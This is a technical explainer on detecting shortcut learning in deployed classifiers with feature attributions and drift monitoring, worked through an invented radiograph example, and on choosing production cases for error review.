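# Using feature attributions to find shortcut learning in deployed classifiers and to decide when to retrain

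## What shortcuts and feature attributions are

Shortcut learning is a common fault in classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs, messages or loan applications into classes. A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. A cue is any property of an input that a model can use, such as an opacity in a lung or a marker in the corner of a radiograph. The fault tends to appear after deployment, when the classifier receives inputs in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Feature attribution techniques score each feature of an input by how much it contributed to one output of the model. Someone responsible for a deployed classifier can use these scores to look for shortcuts and to help decide whether to retrain.

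*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts a well-known case in which a classifier detected pneumonia well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that one hospital left on its scans. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict pneumonia fairly well with little information about the lungs.

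Shortcut learning is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans in the early 1900s, claiming the horse could do arithmetic and tap out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture and face relaxed at the correct tap. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't.

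### Where spurious correlations come from

A shortcut depends on a spurious correlation in the data, which is an association between an irrelevant cue and the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the target and any feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, so data can contain a spurious correlation without the model having learned a shortcut.

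The survey distinguishes correlations by their origin. World-induced correlations hold in reality. Waterbirds, for example, appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a faithful sample of bird photographs will contain that pattern. Sampling-induced correlations arise from how the data was collected. If every waterbird photograph in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does, the signature predicts the class only in that dataset. Most sampling-induced correlations are accidents of selection or measurement, but an attacker can also plant one by poisoning the data. Adding pictures by other photographers would probably break the link between signature and class, whereas faithful sampling, however extensive, would not remove the link between water and waterbirds.

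*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned the bird example into Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers still use to study shortcuts. Each image places a bird from one photo collection on a land or water background from another. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained in the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and background it handled worst, was 60.0%. The same network was near perfect in every group on the training images, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

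### A radiograph classifier with a shortcut

An invented classifier small enough to work through by hand shows how a good average can conceal a shortcut. It examines radiographs for two features, an opacity in the lung and a marker in the corner, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes

score = −2 + 1.5 × opacity + 3 × marker

and predicts disease when the score is above 0. Disease is present exactly when the opacity is, so a classifier that used the opacity alone would never be wrong. Each feature is present in half the training images, and the marker agrees with disease in 95% of them. Four kinds of image are possible:

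| Opacity (and disease) | Marker | Score | Prediction | Share of training images | Share where marker and disease are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 2.5 | disease | 47.5% | 25% |
| present | absent | −0.5 | no disease | 2.5% | 25% |
| absent | present | 1 | disease | 2.5% | 25% |
| absent | absent | −2 | no disease | 47.5% | 25% |

The prediction follows the marker in every row. An opacity adds 1.5, which is not enough to raise the score from −2 to above 0, while the marker adds 3, which is enough on its own. The classifier is therefore wrong only in the two middle rows. These are the conflicting cases, inputs in which the shortcut cue points to the wrong class. They make up 5% of the training images, so the training error is 5%. At a hospital that puts the marker on half its radiographs regardless of disease, they make up 50%, and the classifier does no better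 than chance.

Developers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy on a random held-out portion of the data they collected, which has the same correlations as the training set. If a classifier relies on a shortcut that fails in 5% of cases, it would get about 50 of a thousand held-out radiographs wrong, and its measured accuracy would be 95%. A classifier that detects opacities but misses the faintest tenth of them could have the same accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all pass a test drawn from the same source. A standard fully connected network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

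Measuring accuracy by group would expose the radiograph classifier's reliance on the marker, since it gets 0% of the conflicting cases right even in the training data. But someone can form those groups only after thinking of the marker and recording which images have it. Attributions are attractive because they may reveal a cue nobody had thought of.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Ordinary training does not specify which cue the developers intended a model to use. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the labels, and any cue that lowers the loss can serve this purpose. Geirhos and colleagues use a phrase from linguistics, the "Principle of Least Effort", to describe how networks end up with whichever solution is easiest for them to learn. The architecture, training data, loss and optimiser together determine which solution is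 easiest.

A model can learn a shortcut even when the relevant feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut cue adds no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They generated 1,000 training samples with 300 input dimensions. One dimension gave the label perfectly, another held a shortcut cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time and had ten times the scale, and the remaining 298 were noise. They then trained a linear model with cross-entropy loss and tested it on data in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training sample correctly but fewer than 40% of the test samples.

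Puli and colleagues base their explanation on the margin, the signed distance by which a model gets a sample right. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves toward the solution with the smallest weights that still gives every training sample a margin of at least 1. A cue with a large scale needs only a small weight. The cue alone would misclassify the conflicting cases, but with many noise dimensions the model can fit those few samples individually by memorising their noise. Using the cue and memorising the noise together takes less weight than relying on the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues prove this for linear models when the conflicting cases are under a tenth of the sample, the cue's scale is large enough and there are enough noise dimensions. They report the same behaviour in experiments with neural networks.

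*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a more recent proof for a network with a hidden layer and a relevant feature that is harder to compute. The label depends on whether two input coordinates differ, so neither predicts it alone, while a third coordinate, the shortcut, agrees with the label most of the time. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and its growth then suppresses learning of the other two coordinates. By the time the network has received about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it conflicts. The proof requires the share of conflicting cases to shrink toward zero as the number of dimensions grows. For a constant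 share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well but keeps the shortcut.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as a compressor that minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of its rule and one of the labels that the rule gets wrong. A simple shortcut has a short description, but the description of its errors grows with the dataset, so with enough data a more complex rule gives a shorter total. On this view, more data helps when it includes enough cases where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. More data can also do harm, because it can lead the learner to adopt a complex cue that is itself unreliable. Kasetty et al. tested the theory on a semi-synthetic benchmark, and how far its thresholds carry over to production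 data is open.

The weights of the radiograph classifier are assumed rather than learned in training. Gradient descent run for long enough on two clean binary features would come to rely on the opacity, because only the opacity separates the classes in the 5% of cases where the two features conflict. Real radiographs have thousands of pixels that a network can use to memorise those cases, and a crisp marker is easier to pick up than a faint shadow.

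### How attribution methods assign credit

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that gives each feature's contribution to the model's output at an input x relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a reference input, or set of inputs, that stands for the absence of whatever is in x. Common choices are a black image for pictures, a zero embedding vector for text, and the mean or a sample of the training data for tables. Many methods also aim for completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in the model's output from baseline to input.

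The radiograph classifier gives a score of 2.5 to an image with both the opacity and the marker, and −2 to a baseline with neither. The opacity accounts for 1.5 of the 4.5 difference and the marker for the remaining 3. The classifier gets this image right, but the marker contributes twice as much to the increase in score as the opacity does.

One missed case has an opacity but no marker. Against the same baseline, the attributions are 1.5 for the opacity and 0 for the marker, even though the classifier failed because the marker was missing. The marker gets 0 because any feature that equals its baseline value does. Against a baseline with both features present, the attributions for the same image are 0 for the opacity and −3 for the marker, which shows the effect of the missing marker. Both pairs of attributions are correct, but they are relative to different baselines.

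In a linear model, a feature's credit is its coefficient times the change in its value. Neural networks and tree ensembles need a rule for dividing the credit among features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the main rules in a common notation.

The rule that takes the least compute is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how steeply the output changes with small changes in feature i. One backward pass computes it for all features. It fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at a baseline of x = 0 to 1 at an input of x = 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives x, the only feature, an attribution of zero.

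Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. The result always satisfies completeness. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

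Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee proposed them as a unified measure of feature importance, under the name SHAP values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The procedure reveals the features of an input one at a time, records how much the expected output moves at each step, and averages a feature's effect over all possible orders:

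φᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. Here d is the number of features, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most software estimates the values by sampling. But for tree ensembles, the usual choice for tabular data, the algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) computes the values exactly in polynomial time.

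The definition of v can change the attributions a reviewer sees. An "interventional" v fills in the unknown features with values from reference data, regardless of the known features. A "conditional" v uses values that are likely given the known features. With the training images as the reference, the radiograph classifier's average score is 0.25, and an image with both features scores 2.25 points higher. The interventional version attributes 0.75 of those points to the opacity and 1.5 to the marker, the same ratio as the coefficients. The conditional version attributes 1.09 to the opacity and 1.16 to the marker. Because the marker is present in 95% of images with an opacity, revealing the opacity raises the expected score almost as much as revealing both features, so the opacity is credited with part of the marker's effect. A strong spurious correlation can therefore make the shortcut it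 produced harder to see in the attributions. Lundberg and colleagues compute conditional expectations by default and provide an option that treats features as independent.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backward through the network. Each neuron j distributes its relevance Rⱼ to the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to what they sent forward:

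Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and k runs over all the neurons that feed j

LRP keeps the total the same from layer to layer, and practical variants add a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. LRP distributes f(x) itself, not the change from a baseline. If the rule leaves out the constant −2, it splits the 2.5 points for the radiograph with both features into 0.83 for the opacity and 1.67 for the marker.

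Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional networks, which process an image through stacks of filters. It works on the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps Aₖ each record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. For a class c it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of map k to get a weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

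Enlarging the last layer's map to the size of the image gives a coarse heatmap of the regions that support the class. The heatmap does not satisfy completeness at the pixel level, and because the last layer has few positions, it may not separate a small marker from its surroundings.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It covers a patch p of the input with a reference value and records the drop in output:

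φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

Sliding the patch across an image gives a heatmap, and deleting words one by one does the same for text. On the radiograph with both features, hiding the opacity lowers the score by 1.5 and hiding the marker lowers it by 3. But an image with a grey square resembles nothing in the training data, so the square itself may cause part of the drop.

On a linear model with an all-absent baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all return 1.5 and 3. They differ once features interact. For f = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients assign the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input, while Shapley values assign one half to each feature. Neither answer is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution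 is meaningful only together with the baseline and other choices used to produce it, and they want studies to report those choices.

### What an attribution cannot decide

Even an accurate attribution describes only the model, and whether attributions for deep networks are accurate is an empirical question with its own literature. The marker would contribute the same 3 points if it were a genuine sign of disease, so no calculation on the score can show whether it is a shortcut. That depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes this point with the birds. If the aim were to classify photographs by habitat, the water would be the relevant cue and the bird the spurious one. Sundararajan and colleagues found a milder case in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, where integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf beneath it. A leaf may be fair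 evidence for a butterfly or a shortcut, depending on where people will use the classifier.

Sarpong and Commey warn against reading an attribution as a finding about causes in the world, because most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference and support causal claims only under assumptions that studies rarely state. For example, deleting the marker from a radiograph lowers the classifier's score by 3 but doesn't change the patient's lungs. Someone has to know how the marker got onto the film before calling it a shortcut.

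## Monitoring attributions in production, and what the alarms mean

The true labels for production data often arrive late or never. A hospital may need months to confirm a diagnosis, and a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Monitoring tools therefore track quantities that need no labels, such as inputs, predictions, the model's confidence and, in some products, feature attributions. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) presents attribution drift as a possible early signal of falling accuracy. Attribution drift is a change over time in the distribution or ranking of attributions on production data. It can help to find shortcuts only if attributions change when a shortcut starts to cause errors, and they don't always do so.

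### Comparing live attributions with training attributions

Attribution monitoring has four steps:

1. Compute attributions on the training data and average their absolute values for each feature. This ranks the features by global importance.
2. Record the inputs that the model receives over some period, such as a day, and compute the same averages on them with the same attribution method and baseline.
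3. Compare the two sets of averages.
4. Raise an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold.

SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and hosting models, applies these steps to SHAP values. It makes the comparison with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that originally served to evaluate search engine rankings:

NDCG = DCG / iDCG, where DCG = Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) and iDCG = Σᵢ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

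Here a(f) is the attribution of feature f on the training data, and fᵢ and f′ᵢ are the features in place i of the training and live rankings. If the two rankings agree, NDCG is 1. It falls most when a feature that was important in training drops down the live ranking. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model whose three features (test score, grade average and class rank) reverse order, lowering NDCG to 0.69. The system raises an alert when NDCG is below 0.90. AWS closed the monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

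The invented radiograph classifier shows what this alarm responds to. Relative to a baseline with every feature absent, the marker contributes 3 points in half the training images and the opacity contributes 1.5 points in half, so their mean attributions are 1.5 and 0.75. The table compares the training data with two hospitals where disease is equally common but the marker is no longer correlated with it.

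| | Training data | Hospital where the marker is rare | Hospital where the marker is common but unrelated to disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the marker | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean attribution of the marker | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Mean attribution of the opacity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| NDCG | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Error | 5% | at least 40% | 50% |

Where the marker is rare, the opacity becomes the top-ranked feature. DCG is 0.75 + 1.5 / log₂3 = 1.70, iDCG is 1.5 + 0.75 / log₂3 = 1.97, and their ratio of 0.86 triggers the alert. The alert is justified because half the patients have the disease, but the classifier predicts it for only 10% of all patients.

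When the corner marker is common but unrelated to disease, the error is 50% but there is no alarm, because the average attributions depend only on how often each feature occurs, not on whether the marker agrees with disease. A shortcut present since training may therefore never raise an alarm, since the training attributions used as the baseline already include it. Someone who checked the original ranking could see the corner marker in first place and investigate it without waiting for the ranking to change.

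NDCG can also miss a large change in frequency. It uses the live attributions only to rank the features, and with two features the ranking changes only when the marker's frequency falls below 25%. At 26%, NDCG would still be exactly 1, although the classifier would miss the disease in at least 24% of all images.

Nigenda and colleagues tested adaptive retraining, the computing overhead of data collection and the bias-drift alarms, but they report no test of the attribution alarm. Their paper therefore doesn't show how often an NDCG below 0.90 precedes a loss of accuracy. The method also suits tables better than images or text, because a pixel position, unlike a column, usually changes meaning from one input to the next. For text, Nigenda and colleagues describe a custom monitor that compares the embeddings (numerical representations of whole passages) of incoming texts with those of the training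 texts.

### Tracing a change in predictions to a feature

Shifts in global importance can also help explain an anomaly that someone has already noticed in the predictions. At the hospital where the marker is rare, the share of patients classified as ill drops from 50% to 10%, and the average score drops from 0.25 to −0.95. With a fixed baseline and a method that satisfies completeness, the change in average output equals the sum of the changes in the features' mean attributions. The marker's mean falls by 1.2 and the opacity's doesn't change, so the marker accounts for the whole drop in the average score. This calculation requires signed averages, because absolute values don't add up to the output.

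Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, use Shapley values to identify both the features and the individual inputs that caused a shift in predictions. They point out that such a shift can matter even if accuracy is intact, as when a lender reaches its quarterly target in a month because its applicants differ from those in the training data. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *ShapShift*, divide a change in average predictions among subgroups instead of single features. They define the subgroups by the splits of decision trees, so an analyst could learn, for example, which kinds of applicant account for a change in a bank's approval rate.

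Neither kind of explanation shows whether the new predictions are wrong. The average score would also fall if a hospital began to screen healthier people. Where the marker is common but unrelated to disease, the classifier still labels half the patients as ill, so there is no anomaly to trace.

### Explanation shift

Averages discard much of the information in a set of attributions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares whole distributions instead. The method computes Shapley values for held-out original data and for the new data, then trains a second classifier, the detector, to tell the two sets apart from the attributions alone. The detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a random new case a higher score than a random original one. An AUC near 0.5 means the detector can't tell the two sets apart. If the AUC is higher, the detector's coefficients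 indicate which features the model is using differently.

Comparing attributions has two theoretical advantages over comparing inputs or predictions. A feature that never affects the output has a Shapley value of 0, so changes in it don't set off an alarm. And because Shapley values satisfy completeness, two inputs with different predictions must have different attributions, whereas changes in attributions can cancel out and leave the predictions the same. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the features swap ranges, the distribution of predictions stays the same but the attributions change.

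In one synthetic test, a tree ensemble learned to predict the product of two uncorrelated features, which were then given a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, a standard statistical test found no significant difference in either feature alone (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

This resembles the hospital where the marker is common but unrelated to disease, since each feature keeps its frequency and only the relation between them changes. At that hospital, the share of conflicting cases rises from 5% to 50%, and a detector that learned to recognise them would reach an AUC of about 0.73. But the detectors in the 2023 paper are linear, and a linear detector would stay at 0.5 because the radiograph classifier adds its two features separately, so the distribution of each feature's attributions doesn't change. The linear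 detector worked in the synthetic test because the model multiplied its features, which made each attribution depend on both. A team looking for broken correlations would do better with a detector that can learn interactions, such as a small tree ensemble.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compared explanation shift with other indicators as the correlation between two features grew. Explanation shift had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, compared with 0.52 for NDCG and 0.97 for a simple distance between the old and new predictions. In another test, the new data contained a growing share of a demographic group that was absent from training. Explanation shift scored 0.98, and a statistical test on the raw inputs scored 0.99. Explanation shift therefore did much better than NDCG but little or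 no better than the best simple alternative, although the simple alternatives don't show which features the model is using differently.

These figures measure the size of a shift, not the harm it does. In a test on census data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute exceeds 20 minutes. They then applied it to 2018 data from other states and Puerto Rico. The attributions differed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. The detector's AUC doesn't measure how many more commutes the model got wrong there, and Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict a loss of performance.

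Attribution monitoring also cannot detect concept shift, where the distribution of inputs stays the same but their relation to the label changes. Suppose a table recorded the marker but had no column for the opacity. If the marker stayed in half the rows but became unrelated to disease, the inputs, predictions and attributions would all look the same as before. Mougan Navarro concludes that concept shift is in general undetectable without labels, so refining the attribution method would not help.

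### Estimating the loss of performance

Some monitoring methods, called confidence-based estimators, try to estimate a classifier's accuracy from the probabilities it outputs. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two of them. Difference of confidence assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts every case above a confidence threshold as correct and every other case as wrong, with the threshold set so that this gives the right accuracy on the original data. A third method, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), calculates the expected performance from the probabilities. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) explain in *FMMO* that CBPE is reliable only if those probabilities are well calibrated and the sample is large.

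If a logistic function converts the radiograph scores to probabilities, average confidence is 89% on the training images and 79% where the marker is common but unrelated to disease. Difference of confidence would estimate an accuracy of about 85%, far above the true 50%. ATC would estimate exactly 50%, because the conflicting cases happen to have the lowest confidence. Their confidence is lower only because the classifier still gives the opacity some weight, which pulls against the marker. If the classifier used the marker alone, its confidence would be the same on both sets of images and none of these estimates would change, so a complete shortcut is harder to detect this way than a partial one.

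*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows why every estimate of a classifier's error rate on unlabelled new data needs an assumption about what has changed. The same labelled training data and unlabelled new data can be compatible with one error rate if the relation between inputs and labels is fixed (covariate shift), and with another if only the frequencies of the labels have changed. Newer work also needs such an assumption. For example, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) assumes covariate shift.

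*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) combines a performance estimate with attributions in a method called Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE). XPE first matches each live input with an original one using optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points at the lowest total distance. It gives the live input its match's label and computes the model's loss. It then restores groups of features to their values in the match and records how the loss changes. Shapley values divide the estimated change in loss among the features, so these attributions explain the model's estimated error, unlike ordinary attributions, which explain its output.

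XPE assumes that the shift changes the inputs without changing their labels, as dirt on a camera lens would. For losses between 0 and 1, Decker and colleagues prove that if a transformation connects the two datasets and the label probabilities of connected inputs differ by at most ε, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true average loss.

They applied eight kinds of corruption to small images, including chest X-rays, and checked whether restoring the features that XPE highlighted also restored the model's performance. On the X-rays, the correlation between XPE's scores and the true change in loss ranged from 0.25 to 0.79. The same check on the difference between the ordinary Shapley values of matched inputs, a stand-in for existing attribution monitoring, gave correlations from −0.01 to 0.08. XPE did much worse on tables with missing values, with correlations of 0.12 or below in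 seven of eight tests.

A test on speech came closest to examining a fault in what the model had learned. Decker and colleagues applied a spoken-digit classifier trained only on male voices to groups with more and more women. XPE assigned a growing share of the estimated loss to the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices, while the comparisons based on ordinary attributions barely changed.

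XPE might still miss the radiograph shortcut. Its default distance measure compares inputs value by value, and a crisp marker can change more pixels than a faint opacity. The closest match to an image with an opacity and no marker could then be a healthy lung with no marker. The image would receive the label "no disease", and XPE would count the classifier's mistake as a correct prediction.

### Stable attributions in a failing model

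Zafar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the idea that attribution drift gives early warning. They trained two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and XGBoost models, on five tabular datasets and created drift mostly by adding random noise to the test inputs. They used TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles, to compare the most important features before and after the drift.

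In tests on their synthetic data, the amount of attribution drift was a poor guide to how much performance fell. Gaussian noise reduced the random forest's AUC from 94.71 to 84.55 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but its top five features kept the same order. The XGBoost model's top five did change when the noise reduced its AUC from 95.95 to 83.97. A different kind of noise reduced both models' AUC less but changed their top five more.

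In a separate test, Zafar and colleagues added drift to age and race in COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. They measured the random forest's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model classified as likely to reoffend. The rate rose from 37.84% to 70.39% for the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% for the privileged group, while overall accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among the top five TreeSHAP features before or after the drift, so a monitor restricted to the top five would not have revealed its role.

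Some of the stability that Zafar and colleagues count as a failure is desirable. When they added Gaussian noise to a survey of consumer spending, the random forest's AUC stayed at 87 and its top five features didn't change. It would have been correct to raise an alarm about the inputs, but a reviewer who responded to an alarm about the model would have wasted their time.

Their remedy, the Framework for Model Monitoring and Observability (FMMO), combines attribution comparisons with CBPE and a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. It raises an alarm if any of the three detects a change. The combined alarm fired in all 22 conditions they tabulate, including one where a random forest on German credit data had an AUC of 75.70 both before and after the noise. Every condition contained drift, so FMMO's false alarm rate on ordinary data is unknown. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge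 the risk of alert fatigue.

### Which signals should start an error review

Confirmed errors are the best reason to start a review, and labelling a small random sample of cases can reveal them. At the hospital where the marker is common but unrelated to disease, labelling a hundred images would reveal about 50 errors instead of the expected 5, even though NDCG is 1. A review should also start if errors rise at one site, on one device or in one group of people, even if the overall error rate is steady, or if there are repeated complaints about similar cases.

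Among the signals that need no labels, the strongest reason for a review is a change in predictions that traces back to a feature with no clear relevance to the task. A fall in estimated performance also justifies a review. An NDCG alert or a high explanation-shift AUC is weaker evidence by itself, and deserves priority when the predictions or estimated performance have also changed. Before relying on any of these alarms, a team can run it on past periods when labelled accuracy was acceptable and count how often it fires. This gives the false alarm rate on the team's own data, which is a better basis for setting a threshold than a product's default.

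The first thing to check after an alarm is the data pipeline. Nigenda and colleagues mention a switch of units from feet to inches, which can ruin predictions even when nothing is wrong with the model. Decker and colleagues note that retraining would not help if a sensor were defective, which is one reason not to let a drift alarm trigger retraining automatically.

Teams should also schedule reviews that don't depend on alarms. The first should come soon after deployment, because any shortcut learned in training is already in the model. Others should follow whenever the classifier is used with a new site, device or population.

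## Choosing production cases and computing their attributions

Whether a review follows a drift alarm, a run of complaints or a regular schedule, the team has to choose a set of production cases, called the review set, and compute attributions for them. The review set should include correct predictions as well as confirmed errors, because the team can't tell from errors alone whether the classifier uses a cue all the time or only when it fails.

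### Assembling the review set

A random sample of all confirmed errors is better than a selection of the most confident or embarrassing ones, because how often a pattern appears in the sample then estimates how often it appears among all errors. False positives and missed cases need separate samples. For example, the only errors of the invented radiograph classifier that show the marker are false positives. At a hospital where 10% of images have the marker, regardless of disease, nine in ten errors are missed cases, so a single sample would contain few images with the marker.

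The team then matches each error with one or two correct predictions from the same true class, site, device and month. The match for a missed case is a sick patient whom the classifier detected. In the radiograph example, every such match differs from the missed case only in having a marker. The team shouldn't match on a cue it already suspects, since that would remove the contrast it is looking for.

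Cases should also come from several sites and periods. If a hospital puts a marker on every film, the marker's presence can't separate the classifier's errors from its correct predictions at that hospital. Adding other hospitals, or months before and after a change of equipment, makes incidental cues vary. It also raises the chance that some inputs contain the cue, which a controlled study described later found to be necessary.

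The number of errors to draw depends on how rare a pattern the team wants to catch. If a pattern is behind a share p of errors, the probability that n randomly drawn errors contain at least one instance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a pattern behind 5% of errors, 60 errors contain at least one instance with a probability of about 95%. Rarer patterns need far more:

| Share of errors with the pattern | Errors needed for a 95% chance of at least one instance |
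|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These are minimums. A single instance can look like a coincidence, and to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three instances of a pattern behind 5% of errors, the team needs 124 errors. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every instance. If the attributions show the cue in only half of them, the effective share is 2.5% and the team needs 119 errors for a 95% chance of finding one. Spreading 60 errors evenly over four sites leaves 15 per site. That gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one instance of a pattern behind 20% of a site's errors, but only a 54% chance if the pattern is behind 5% of them.

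### Late and missing labels

A team can't confirm an error until it has the label. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) uses a detector that fires when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the detector fired soon after the model began to degrade, but with delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it hadn't fired by the time the simulation ended.

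Cases whose labels arrive early may also differ from the rest. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) give the example of card fraud, which a chargeback may confirm only after weeks. They warn that evaluating only the verified cases can bias the results. The known frauds in a review set from last week's payments would mainly be those that come to light fastest. It is safer to draw cases from a period old enough for nearly all labels to have arrived, and to get quick labels for a few recent cases. For performance estimates, Prati and de Faria count each unlabelled case according to the model's calibrated probabilities until its label arrives. This can keep a dashboard current, but it can't supply errors for review.

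Some labels never arrive because an earlier decision prevented the outcome, a problem known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a court, which learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in diagnostic testing, credit, hiring and content moderation. Often the classifier itself makes the earlier decision, so a lender's review set, for example, can include mistaken approvals but no mistaken rejections.

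Selective labels can create a spurious correlation. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart that only an invasive test can confirm. Some forms don't show on an ECG. If a patient's ECG looks normal, doctors order the test mainly when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have a hidden form of the disease, so a model trained only on tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. In the most selective version of the paper's simulation, being selected for testing raises the odds of hidden disease about sixfold among patients with the most normal inputs, while the odds for untested patients in that group fall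 to about a fifth. Selection doesn't change the odds among tested patients with the most abnormal inputs.

Schubert and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real data. They fine-tuned three ECG models on tested patients. The models' AUC was 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones, which is worse than guessing. Some of the gap may arise because the outcome was a procedure to restore blood flow for tested patients but a major cardiac event within 30 days for untested ones. Reviewing errors among tested patients would be unlikely to expose the reversal, because the correlation holds for them.

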